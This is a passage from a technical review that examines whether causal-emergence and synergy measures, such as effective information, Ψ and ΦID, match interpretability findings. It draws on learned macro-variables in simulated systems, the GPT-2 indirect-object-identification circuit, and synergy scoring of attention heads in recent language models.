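In the epidemic test, the detailed state consisted of two noisy copies of each share. Even when trained with almost no data from the region where fewer than a third of people were susceptible, NIS+ predicted ten steps ahead better than the other networks Yang and colleagues tried. To compare its dynamics with the true equations, they had to convert the equations into the coordinates the encoder had learned. The two then agreed well. The learned pair of variables is therefore a smooth relabelling of the true pair, and neither learned coordinate has to equal either share.

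Neither method could be expected to do better than this, because an invertible relabelling leaves Ψ unchanged, just as it left EI unchanged in the equality network, and the NIS+ decoder can undo the relabelling. A relabelled variable still counts as a match in variables.

In the bit-string test, the parity of the first five bits stays the same from one string to the next 99% of the time, and so does the sixth bit. The parity has a true Ψ of 0.92 bits, and McSharry and colleagues' estimate converged to this value. The parity could be read from the learned variable V with high accuracy, but the sixth bit could not. When they removed the sum over parts from the objective and rewarded only self-prediction, the network learned the sixth bit instead.

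They also trained a recurrent network to predict the next string, and it too encoded only the sixth bit. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the network minimised squared error. Knowing the parity of the next string doesn't help to predict any one of its bits, so encoding the parity would not have reduced that error.

The parity does not have a higher Ψ than every other variable, either. Taking the whole string as V also gives 0.92 bits, because the sixth bit adds the same amount to both terms. The researchers limited V to a single number, which probably helped to exclude the whole string. They then trained a second variable with a penalty for sharing information with the first, and it became the XOR of the parity and the sixth bit, which they had not planned. Any two of these three bits determine the third, as with w, x and y in the equality network.

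In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, a glider is a pattern that cycles through four shapes as it moves. A decoder could identify the shape from the learned variable V 53% of the time, compared with 25% by chance and 35% for a variable trained only on self-prediction. V passed the emergence check because its adjusted Ψ was positive, so a variable can pass and still leave out much of what matters about the system.

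EI and Ψ also give different results for the same variable. Yang and colleagues calculated Ψ for the variables NIS+ had learned. In the epidemic, EI indicated emergence even at very low noise, while Ψ was positive only once the noise passed a certain level. In the flock, Ψ was strongly negative throughout. The likely reason is redundancy, since the epidemic data contained two near-copies of each share.

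### Which directions maximise EI

For linear systems, Liu and colleagues solved the problem exactly. The detailed state follows xₜ₊₁ = A·xₜ + noise, where A is an n × n matrix, and the macrostate is y = W·x, with k dimensions. The greatest possible causal emergence, in nats per dimension, is

ΔJ* = (1/k)·Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ ln|λᵢ| − (1/n)·Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ ln|λᵢ| + η

Here λ₁ to λₙ are the eigenvalues of A, sorted from largest to smallest in absolute value. An eigenvalue is the factor by which one pattern in the state grows or shrinks at each step. The best W extracts the k patterns with the largest factors, which in a stable system fade most slowly. Its rows span the corresponding left eigenvectors of A.

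One of their examples is heat flowing between four connected points, with eigenvalues of 0.87, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.23. With η = 0, keeping one variable gives a causal emergence of 0.67 nats, while keeping two gives only 0.39 by the same formula. The single variable is a weighted sum of the four temperatures, with weights of 0.59, 0.79, 0.17 and 0.03.

This pattern is general. The average of the k largest logarithms never rises as k grows, so EI per dimension favours keeping as few variables as possible. The exception is a rotation, whose two eigenvalues are equal in size and have to be kept together. This may be why the score for the spring, which oscillates, peaked at two variables. The average of the k largest logarithms is also never below the average of all of them, so the formula gives zero or positive emergence for every linear system, and finding emergence is not informative in itself.

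Yang and colleagues applied NIS+ to brain scans of 830 people watching the same film, with activity summarised in 100 regions. Causal emergence was highest with a single variable, but 27 variables gave better predictions several steps ahead. They suspect that the larger model overfitted. Dividing EI by the number of dimensions also favours fewer variables, so it may have contributed to the single variable's higher score.

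Liu and colleagues' solution needs an additional condition. For example, if A has rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.4), its eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0.4, but averaging the two coordinates gives macro dynamics with a factor of 5.45, which breaks the bound their proof relies on. The bound holds if A is symmetric, as in the heat example, or if y must follow its own equation exactly. A trained network's activations are unlikely to have symmetric dynamics, so anyone applying the result to them should require y to follow its own equation exactly.

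### How these directions differ from features

A sparse autoencoder and the EI solution both return directions in activation space, but they use different criteria to choose them. Suppose two independent features lie along perpendicular axes and each is active on 1% of inputs. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes both coordinates non-zero whenever either feature is active, which roughly doubles the number of active coordinates. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the original axes. EI is the same for both sets of axes, because the best W is determined only up to an invertible mixing of its rows. The linear solution therefore identifies a subspace but, like EI in the equality network, doesn't identify the variables in it.

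EI also ranks directions by how long they persist, which SAE training does not take into account. A feature that appears on one token and is gone by the next would have an eigenvalue near zero, so maximising EI would discard it early, even if the network relied on it heavily. W can also keep at most as many directions as the space has dimensions, while an SAE's dictionary usually has many more.

Ψ depends on the axes because its sum runs over individual neurons. For example, suppose f and g are independent Gaussian features, and each has a correlation of 0.9 with its own value at the next token.

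| How neurons store f | Information f carries about its future | Sum over neurons | Ψ of f |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron holds f | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0 |
| Three neurons each hold f | 1.20 | 3.59 | −2.40 |
| One neuron holds f + g, another f − g | 1.20 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

*All values in bits.*

Ψ is therefore highest for features that are mixed with others across neurons, which could be useful because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. However, when f and g each have their own neuron, f + g still scores 0.45 and f scores 0, so maximising Ψ would return a blend of two features that the network keeps separate. The unplanned XOR in the bit-string test is one such blend.

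### Has anyone searched a trained network?

Nobody appears to have run either method on the activations of a trained network. McSharry and colleagues did score two trained networks, but they treated each network's representation as V and the original data as the parts, so they did not look for variables among the network's own neurons. The adjusted Ψ was 0 for the recurrent network's hidden state and about −28 for a standard encoder trained on brain scans.

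The closest work is *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (Rajpal and Goodman, 2026). Rajpal and Goodman generated time series from six three-dimensional systems, most of them chaotic, and projected each into ten dimensions with a random rotation and some noise. They fed the series into a reservoir, a recurrent network of 500 neurons whose random weights stay fixed, and then into a trained linear layer called the bottleneck. A linear readout then predicted the next step. Networks with a bottleneck could predict series under unseen rotations and from three systems absent from training, but networks without one could not.

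They took V to be the first three principal components of the bottleneck's activity, the three directions in which it varies most, and the parts to be the 500 reservoir neurons. They calculated Ψ after each of 100 epochs, using a Gaussian formula that detects only linear dependence. Ψ first fell and then rose, while the prediction error fell throughout. After training, networks whose V predicted its own future better had lower errors. Among networks whose V predicted its own future equally well, errors were higher when individual neurons predicted V well.

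The researchers conclude that the learned representation becomes causally emergent. However, they report Ψ relative to its size at the first epoch and acknowledge that it can be negative in large systems, so their curve shows that Ψ increased but not that it rose above zero, the threshold for emergence. Training changes only how the bottleneck combines the reservoir neurons, so the rise in Ψ reflects a better summary of a fixed random network.

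The study compared V with the true state of the system that generated the data. The two became more similar as the bottleneck widened, up to the width of the input. But the study didn't examine features, circuits or the effects of interventions, and it never trained V to maximise Ψ.

### The smallest test that would count

Small transformers trained on hidden Markov processes would suit a first test. Their activations form a time series with one step per token, and the learned variables could be compared with the belief states that theory predicts.

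1. Train a small transformer on two independent Mess3 processes, one that changes state slowly and one that changes quickly, and record the residual stream at every position.
2. Use linear regression to predict each position's activations from those at the previous position. This gives an estimate of A, whose slowest directions are the linear solution. Then train NIS+ and a Ψ-maximising network on the same data, with the last layer's neurons as the parts for Ψ.
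3. Train an SAE on the same activations and group its entries, as Levinson did.
4. On new sequences, check whether each learned variable predicts the belief about each process and whether the beliefs predict the learned variable. A match in variables requires both.
5. Repeat everything with an untrained transformer, and compare the results with the same number of principal components.
6. Replace a learned variable with its value from another sequence and compare the network's next-token predictions with an ideal observer's, as Ehrlich and colleagues did for beliefs.

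On average, each step multiplies a Mess3 belief's distance from the centre of its triangle by the same factor that Piotrowski and colleagues found in the attention weights. This factor would be 0.85 if the chance of moving to each other state were 0.05, and 0.55 if it were 0.15. The linear theory therefore predicts that maximising EI per dimension should favour the two dimensions of the slow belief and drop those of the fast one, although the network needs both to predict the next token. The accuracy requirement in NIS+ works against dropping them, so the outcome would depend on how much error the researcher tolerates. If the method kept both beliefs over a wide range of tolerances, that would be good evidence for it.

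### The verdict for learned variables

The searches find variables that match the known ones in several simulated systems, up to an invertible change of coordinates, but they fail on the glider. No one has compared a learned variable with a feature or a causal variable inside a trained network.

There is little evidence on whether these learned variables correspond to the components that interpretability methods pick out. Yang and colleagues traced the learned variables back to the right group of birds in the flock, but no study has traced such variables back to the neurons or heads of a network that performs a task.

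These studies also did not test whether the variables match in effect, because none of them changed a learned variable inside a network to see how the network's behaviour changed.

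## The indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2

Researchers have not yet searched a trained network for variables that maximise emergence, but one group has measured synergy between attention heads whose roles other researchers had already worked out. The heads belong to GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification (IOI). Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced the circuit behind this prediction in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022).

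### How the circuit picks a name

To predict a token, the model gives every candidate a score called a logit. Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

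The circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads. Head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Class | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about each token to the position after it |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Attend from the second "John" to the word after the first |
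| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the "John is repeated" signal to the end of the sentence |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy the name they attend to into the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over when the name movers fail |

Information passes between them in this order:

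1. At the second "John", the duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream.
2. The same signal also arrives by another route. The previous-token heads have copied information about the first "John" to the next word, "went". The induction heads use it to attend from the second "John" to "went", and their output also carries the position of the first "John".
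3. At the final word, "to", the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and copy the signal forward. The S stands for the subject, John.
4. The name movers, also at "to", attend to the earlier names. The signal steers them away from "John", so they mostly attend to "Mary" and copy it.

Wang and colleagues found most of these heads by working backwards from the output with a method they call path patching. They ran the model on an IOI sentence and on a version with three unrelated names. They then replaced one head's output in the first run with its value from the second, only along the direct route to a chosen target, and held the other heads fixed. Replacing the output of 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 greatly reduced the logit difference when the target was the output logits. They found the S-inhibition heads by using the name movers as the next target, and continued in this way towards the start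 of the model.

They also separated two signals in the S-inhibition heads' output: the position of the first "John" and the name "John" itself. They reversed or randomised each signal separately and found that the logit difference was close to 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name. Each variable is 1 when its signal is correct and −1 when it is reversed, and the name variable is 0 for a random name. Reversing the position signal alone made the model prefer "John".

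When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference surprisingly fell by only 5%. They then repeated path patching on the ablated model and found eight "backup" heads that had become more important. They suspect that dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, taught the model to compensate for missing parts.

To test the whole circuit, they mean-ablated every head outside it, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. This removes information about which name is repeated but keeps other information, such as that a name should come next. The circuit alone kept 87% of the logit difference. However, the account is incomplete. A search for the worst cases found sets of circuit heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, with a gap of up to 3.09 in the logit difference.

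Indirect object identification doesn't require the circuit found in GPT-2. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained a one-layer model with two attention heads on a symbolic version of the task, and the model reached perfect accuracy.

### Scoring a head by what it adds

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, measured how IOI heads work together by ablating a group of them and restoring its members in different combinations. L(C) is the loss when only the heads in C work normally and the rest of the group stays ablated. For IOI, the loss is the logit difference with its sign reversed. The gain from restoring head i when the heads in C already work is

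gain(i | C) = L(C) − L(C ∪ {i})

Each head has one gain for every context C. The solo gain, π, is the gain when no other head in the group works. Three scores follow:

- **Uniqueness** is the smallest gain in any context.
- **Redundancy** is the solo gain minus the smallest gain.
- **Synergy** is the largest gain minus the solo gain.

They add up to the largest gain. The next table shows them for head A when the group has only one other head, B.

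| Arrangement | A's gain alone | A's gain once B works | Uniqueness | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In series: the output needs both | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| In parallel: either is enough | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Each does half the work | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B turns A's effect from helpful to harmful | 0.5 | −1 | −1 | 1.5 | 0 |

There are also scores for pairs. For heads i and j, one takes the gain from restoring both and subtracts the two separate gains:

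Δᵢⱼ(C) = L(C ∪ {i}) + L(C ∪ {j}) − L(C ∪ {i, j}) − L(C)

The pair's synergy is the largest positive Δ over all contexts, and its redundancy is the absolute value of the most negative Δ. The same pair can have both synergy and redundancy because the two values come from different contexts.

Aghilar and colleagues score uniqueness, redundancy and synergy separately because a single signed number per pair can hide cooperation. For example, when the output is the XOR of three random bits, knowing two of the bits doesn't help predict it. Some standard pair scores are therefore 0, and others spread the three-way effect over the pairs as values of plus or minus 1/4. The new method gives each bit a uniqueness of 0, a redundancy of 0 and a synergy of 1/2.

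The scores have the same names as the terms of PID, but PID uses only the heads' activity, without intervention. Suppose head A computes which of two equally likely names is right, and head B copies A's result to the output. The activity of either head is enough to determine the answer, so PID gives 1 bit of redundancy and no synergy. But restoring only one head does not help, because the output needs both, so the intervention method scores the pair as purely synergistic. Studies that compute synergy from head activity while a model generates text could therefore find the same chain of heads redundant.

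The last row of the table shows another difference from PID. Here a head can have high redundancy because it is harmful in some context, even if no other head duplicates its function.

### Ten heads in 1,024 combinations

Aghilar and colleagues chose ten heads from the circuit to cover five known roles: the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, and one head each from the induction, duplicate-token and previous-token classes. They tested all 1,024 on/off combinations of these heads under mean ablation. They averaged over 30 sentences and repeated the experiment with five random seeds, which changed the sentences but not the model. The whole experiment took about 21 minutes on one processor.

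The next table shows their average pair scores for each combination of roles and whether Wang and colleagues found a direct connection between the two.

| Roles | Direct connection | Synergy | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction, S-inhibition | yes | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Previous-token, induction | yes | 0.282 | 0.000 |
| Duplicate-token, S-inhibition | yes | 0.266 | 0.000 |
| S-inhibition, name mover | yes | 0.203 | 0.166 |
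| Induction, name mover | no | 0.201 | 0.203 |
| Previous-token, S-inhibition | no | 0.132 | 0.003 |
| Duplicate-token, name mover | no | 0.118 | 0.149 |
| Previous-token, name mover | no | 0.071 | 0.086 |
| Duplicate-token, previous-token | no | 0.024 | 0.067 |
| Duplicate-token, induction | no | 0.000 | 0.226 |
| Two name movers | same role | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | same role | 0.200 | 0.039 |

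### Did the scores recover the known circuit?

Aghilar and colleagues say that their method "recovers the known circuit structure". They picked the heads from the published list, so the method can't have recovered which heads belong to the circuit, but it might recover how the heads are connected. Here the results are better than one might expect. Of the ten pairings between different roles, the four with a direct connection have the four highest synergy scores, although the fourth-highest score is only 0.002 above the fifth. The highest redundancy is between the duplicate-token and induction heads, which supply the same position signal by different routes. In the terms of the two-head example, heads in series score as synergistic and heads in parallel as redundant.

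The claim fails for heads with the same role. Aghilar and colleagues predicted redundancy among name movers and among S-inhibition heads. They report that the prediction held and describe these pairs as "redundancy-dominated". But they measured more synergy than redundancy in both groups, 0.272 against 0.165 for name movers and 0.200 against 0.039 for S-inhibition heads. Elsewhere they correctly describe the S-inhibition pairs as mildly synergistic.

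Another of their figures must be wrong. They name heads 5.5 and 7.3 as the most synergistic pair, with synergy exceeding redundancy by about 0.193. But this is one of the four pairs of an induction head with an S-inhibition head, whose excess averages 0.380, and the largest value in a group can't be below its average.

Agreement with a published circuit is a weak test. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) checked a head in another language model, Pythia-160M, that earlier researchers had labelled a previous-token head. The head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of 150 ordinary texts. Counts of the heads in the GPT-2 circuit also differ. The original circuit has 26, but Haklay and colleagues list 18, in six groups, because they leave out the backup heads.

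### Heads with weak solo effects

The main finding that Aghilar and colleagues report about GPT-2 is that some heads do little alone but a lot in combination.

| Head | Role | Solo gain | Uniqueness | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.235 | −0.245 | 0.010 | 1.018 |
| 9.9 | Name mover | −0.052 | −0.271 | 0.219 | 0.586 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | −0.020 | −0.041 | 0.021 | 0.461 |
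| 9.6 | Name mover | 0.153 | −1.214 | 1.368 | 0.038 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 0.467 | 0.320 | 0.147 | 1.348 |

They describe heads 10.0, 9.9 and 4.11 as nearly invisible to patching one head at a time, based on their claim that the solo gain is the same as an ordinary patching score. But the solo gain comes from restoring one head while the other nine stay ablated, whereas ordinary patching changes one head in an otherwise intact model. Wang and colleagues patched single heads in an intact model, and 9.9 and 10.0 were among the first they found. They found 4.11 the same way when they targeted the induction heads.

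A name mover is of little use without the S-inhibition heads, because nothing steers it away from the repeated name. This may be why name mover head 10.0 has a negative solo gain. The effect is not especially weak, since it is slightly larger in magnitude than the 0.222 of S-inhibition head 7.3.

Fully ablating a single name mover might still do little damage to an otherwise intact model, since the backup heads compensate. Path patching avoids this problem because it holds the other heads fixed. Aghilar and colleagues' 1,024 combinations already include the case where one head is off and the other nine work, so they could report the gain for that case without running the model again.

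Head 9.6 has the most negative uniqueness of the ten. In its worst context, restoring it lowered the logit difference by 1.214. Aghilar and colleagues connect this with backup behaviour, but Wang and colleagues list 9.6 as one of the three main name movers. In the original study, removing 9.6 from the circuit after 9.9 and 10.0 raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, which may be the same effect. Aghilar and colleagues don't say which context was worst, so the cause is unclear. The head's redundancy of 1.368 mostly reflects the drop in its worst context, so it isn't evidence that other heads duplicate its work.

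### The analysis of 26 heads

In an appendix, Aghilar and colleagues extend the analysis to 26 heads, which they describe as the full IOI circuit. Only 23 of these are in Wang and colleagues' list. Heads 5.6, 11.3 and 11.6 replace three of the backup heads, 9.7, 10.2 and 11.9. There are about 67 million ways to switch 26 heads on and off, so the method has to sample from them.

Of the 325 pairs, 204 had more synergy than redundancy, and the other 121 had more redundancy. Induction heads and S-inhibition heads were again the most synergistic pairing, with a synergy of 0.475 and a redundancy of 0.045. But name movers now had slightly more redundancy than synergy with one another (0.236 against 0.203), as did S-inhibition heads (0.158 against 0.148), so the prediction that failed with ten heads narrowly held with 26. The scores also matched the circuit's connections less closely, with the four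 directly connected pairings ranking first, second, fourth and seventh for synergy.

The scores of individual heads depended heavily on which other heads were in the analysis. The solo gain of head 8.6 fell from 0.467 to 0.017, and that of head 9.6 fell from 0.153 to −0.299. This also suggests that heads outside the chosen group stayed active in both experiments, because if they had all been off, restoring a single head would have had about the same effect each time.

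The negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, had the highest solo gains of all 26 heads, at 1.052 and 1.169. But Wang and colleagues found that these heads lower the logit difference in the intact model. Without the S-inhibition heads, the negative name movers probably attend more to "John" and lower its logit, which raises the logit difference. When the S-inhibition heads work, the negative name movers attend to "Mary" and lower its logit instead. A head's solo gain can therefore have the opposite sign to its effect in the intact model.

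### Scoring heads without a task

Aghilar and colleagues' method needs a known behaviour to measure, so researchers cannot use it to look for unknown capabilities. *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) uses a score that needs no target behaviour.

Bouchaffra's theory treats the attention heads in a layer as players in a game, and under simplifying assumptions, a group's value reduces to an entropy. For each of 500 maths word problems, Bouchaffra recorded the tokens each head attended to most. The score for a pair of heads is their mutual information, which can't be negative. The score for three heads is positive if they are synergistic and negative if they are redundant. Every triple tested in GPT-2, BERT and TinyLlama had a negative score, and Bouchaffra concludes that the heads are redundant.

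The sample size explains these numbers at least as well. The entropy of 500 samples can't exceed ln 500, or 6.215 nats, and nearly all pairs in BERT's first layer scored 6.215. They would get this score if each problem produced a distinct pattern in every head, because any head's pattern would then identify the problem and so determine every other head's pattern, whatever the heads were doing. The same reasoning gives the published score for heads 0, 1 and 2 in GPT-2's first layer. If head 1 has an entropy of 5.403 and every other single and joint entropy is at the ceiling, the score is −(6.215 + 5.403 + 6.215 − 3 × 6.215 + 6.215), or −5.403, exactly as reported.

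The scores were somewhat useful for choosing which heads to remove. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of GPT-2's heads raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 28.4 to 33.4, while removing random heads raised it to about 38. But when nearly all the joint entropies are at their maximum, the ranking mostly reflects how varied each head's own attention pattern is. The ranking also puts head 0.1 among the first to remove, although it is a duplicate-token head in the IOI circuit. Bouchaffra did not test the pruned model on IOI.

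### How stable is the circuit itself?

Any comparison between synergy scores and the circuit also depends on how firmly the circuit is established. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test in which the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference, with small changes to the method:

- Ablating the connections outside the circuit, instead of whole heads, gave much higher scores. The median was well above 100% when they kept to the token positions that the circuit specifies, which means that the circuit alone favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.
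- Replacing activations with values from another sentence, instead of an average, gave lower scores.
- Ignoring the circuit's token positions, and ablating at every position, also gave lower scores.
- Calculating the percentage for each sentence and then averaging gave higher scores than calculating it from the averages.

Scores also varied widely from sentence to sentence, so the circuit matches the model on average but not in many individual cases.

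Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation method partly defines the task. Mean ablation preserves the information that a name should come next, so it finds the heads that choose between names. Zero ablation, which sets activations to zero, removes that information too, so the circuit must also include the components that supply it. They illustrate this with a tiny transformer whose true algorithm is known because it was compiled from a program. One of its connections carries only the positions of tokens, which are the same for every input, so it belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not when the replacement comes from another input. The synergy scores also depend on the ablation method, because each one is a difference between ablated models.

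In newer models, the method for finding a circuit matters even more. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used two automated methods to find circuits for IOI and five other tasks in models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The circuits consisted of attention heads and the blocks of neurons between them. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, meaning that 23% of the components in either circuit were in both. One method's circuits for different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56.

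These circuits were also not very specific to their tasks. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating other tasks' circuits did with one method, and by 5.4 points more with the other. The conclusions held under both zero and mean ablation, so the instability came from how the components were chosen.

### Would synergy find the circuit unaided?

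Nobody appears to have scored all 144 heads for synergy. The closest thing to a test is the 26-head analysis, which happened to include three heads from outside Wang and colleagues' circuit. They ranked 19th, 21st and 26th in synergy. Three heads chosen at random would all fall in the bottom eight about 2% of the time, so this is mildly encouraging, but three heads are very few. Synergy also clearly failed to pick out head 9.6, a main name mover, which ranked last in the ten-head analysis and 18th in the larger one.

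A full search would face three difficulties. First, there are about 2 × 10⁴³ combinations of 144 heads, so the largest and smallest gains would depend on which combinations the researchers sampled. Second, if every head were ablated at the start, no information could pass between tokens, and restoring one head would rarely help. The solo gain would then be close to zero for most heads, so synergy would roughly equal the largest gain. Third, some heads do general work that many tasks need, and these would probably score highly on IOI without being specific to it.

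A fair test could work as follows:

1. Ablate a few randomly chosen heads at a time, so that the model stays close to its normal state, and calculate the scores of all 144 heads from these samples. At the speed of the ten-head experiment, 100,000 combinations would take about seven hours.
2. Compare the 26 most synergistic heads with the circuit. Random sets of 26 would share 4.7 heads with it on average, and random sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the circuit would share 7.2.
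3. Rank the heads by the effect of ablating each one alone in the intact model. Synergy is useful only if it finds more of the circuit than this simpler method does.
4. Repeat the search for an unrelated task, and set aside the heads that score highly on both.

Perfect agreement is too much to expect. Two sets of 26 heads with the 0.23 overlap that Li and Subramani found would share about ten, so even 12 or 13 would be a good result for a synergy score.

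### The verdict for the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues identified two variables, the position and the name of the repeated person. The synergy scores are amounts attached to heads and pairs of heads, so they provide no variables to compare with these two.

Aghilar and colleagues took their heads from the circuit, so it is untested whether their method would pick out the same heads. With ten heads, their pair scores do reflect which roles feed into which. This is some evidence that the method can recover connections between parts already identified.

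The scores come from ablations, so they measure effects by design, but they don't show that the most synergistic heads match the circuit in effect. Testing that would require ablating those heads in the intact model and comparing the damage with that from ablating the circuit.

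## Synergistic attention heads in large language models

The GPT-2 scores measured how much each head helps with a single task. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, scored every attention head in newer models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families without measuring performance on any task. In DeepSeek V2 Lite, which sends each token to a few of many subnetworks called experts, they scored the experts instead of the heads. They adapted their method from neuroscience, where a similar analysis found that synergy in the human brain is concentrated in regions associated with complex thought.

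### How the ranking works

1. The researchers gave each model about ten prompts in each of six categories, from correcting a grammatical mistake to writing a poem, and let it generate 100 tokens in reply to each.
2. At every generated token, they recorded the size of each head's output, which is the length of its output vector. This gives one series of 100 numbers per head and prompt.
3. They applied integrated information decomposition (ΦID) to the series of every pair of heads and averaged the resulting synergy and redundancy over tokens and prompts.
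4. They averaged each head's values over all its pairs, ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtracted the second rank from the first.

The heads with the highest resulting ranks are called the synergistic core. They lie mostly in the middle layers, while the early and late layers are mostly redundant.

Mediano, Rosas and colleagues extended PID to systems that change over time in *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (2021). ΦID starts from the information that the present states of two parts give about their next states:

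I(X¹ₜ, X²ₜ; X¹ₜ₊₁, X²ₜ₊₁)

It classifies this information by how the two parts hold it now and how they will hold it at the next step. There are four possibilities at each step (redundant, unique to one part, unique to the other, or synergistic), which makes 16 terms. For example, if one part copies its state to the other, information that was unique becomes redundant.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues use two of the 16 terms. Persistent redundancy is information that each head's output size gives on its own, both now and at the next token. Persistent synergy is information that only the two output sizes together give, both now and at the next token.

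Like PID, ΦID needs a rule for redundancy. Riedl and Rosas report that the study used the smaller-of-the-two rule, which Barrett proposed in *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing* (2014). The study's methods section gives Williams and Beer's original formula instead, although Rosas is an author of both the study and the paper with Riedl. Under Barrett's rule, persistent redundancy is the smallest of the four mutual informations between either head at the current token and either head at the next.

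### Unrelated heads can score as synergistic

To see what the score responds to, suppose two heads have no influence on each other and their output sizes are Gaussian series that are equally steady from one token to the next. Let m be the information that a head's output size gives about its own next value, and k the information it gives about the other head's next value. Persistent redundancy is k, and persistent synergy is 2m − k.

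| Output sizes of the two heads | Correlation from one token to the next | Persistent redundancy | Persistent synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.9 | 1.20 | 0 |
| Correlated at 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.16 | 2.23 |
| Unrelated | 0.9 | 0 | 2.40 |
| Unrelated | 0.3 | 0 | 0.14 |

*Redundancy and synergy in bits. The formula does not apply to identical heads, which have only one series between them.*

The unrelated, steady heads have the highest synergy, at 2.40 bits, although neither head uses the other's information. This equals all the information that the pair's present state provides about its future. ΦID also assigns each head 1.20 bits of unique information, and negative terms elsewhere cancel the excess.

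The copy gate showed the same weakness. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (2026) shows that the smaller-of-the-two rule gives the largest synergy of any decomposition without negative terms, and cites Varley's finding that this synergy can increase when a system is broken up. In *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics* (2025), a weakly coupled system splits its information equally between redundancy and synergy.

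Real heads influence one another, so part of their measured synergy may come from cooperation. But a head can also rank highly because its output size changes slowly and differs from that of other heads. Pairing one head's series from one prompt with another head's series from a different prompt could separate the two explanations. This would keep each head's steadiness but remove any interaction, so any remaining synergy would not be evidence of cooperation. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues do not describe such a control. They do show that the layer pattern is absent early in the training of another model, Pythia-1B, so the architecture alone cannot explain it. But training could also produce heads with steady outputs.

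### What a head's output size leaves out

A head's output is a vector, and its length does not determine its direction. For example, the modular addition network embeds every number at the same distance from the centre of a circle, so you could not tell from the vector's length which number the network had received. Similarly, a name mover head in GPT-2 might write equally long vectors for "Mary" and "John". Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the size of a head's output can't capture its full content.

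They also measure the size of each head's output before the layer's output matrix, which converts the heads' outputs into what the layer adds to the residual stream. This matrix can enlarge one head's contribution and shrink another's, so a head with a large measured output may not have a large effect.

Timing also matters. ΦID relates output sizes at one generated token to those at the next. When one head passes information to a head in a later layer while the model processes a single token, ΦID treats both heads' activity as simultaneous. The measurements also start at the first generated token, whereas many heads in the GPT-2 circuit act earlier, while the model processes the prompt.

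The study leaves out the feed-forward blocks, the layers of neurons that follow attention. These hold a large share of a transformer's parameters, and researchers suspect that they store much of its factual knowledge. The ranking would therefore not include synergy between neurons, such as the multiplication of waves in modular addition.

### What happens when researchers damage or train the core

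The best evidence that the ranking identifies something important comes from three interventions.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues removed heads one after another, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved from those of the intact model. The intact and altered models read the same text, so early differences could not build up as the reply went on. In all four models tested, removing heads in this order changed the probabilities more than removing them in random order, though a larger change does not always mean worse performance.

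They then added random noise to the weights of the 25% most synergistic heads and tested the models on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Accuracy fell much more than when they added noise to random heads. It fell least when they added noise to the most redundant heads.

In the last experiment, they fine-tuned a small mathematical model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, while updating only half of its attention heads. Under reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, training the most synergistic half gave higher accuracy than training a random half or the most redundant half. Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical variation between runs and corrected for small samples, was about 1.4 against the random halves and 5.0 against the redundant half.

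With only five runs per method, a Hedges' g of 1.4 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04 in a standard t-test. The advantage over random heads is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The researchers also chose each run's best checkpoint by its score on the benchmark itself, which probably inflates the accuracy of all three methods.

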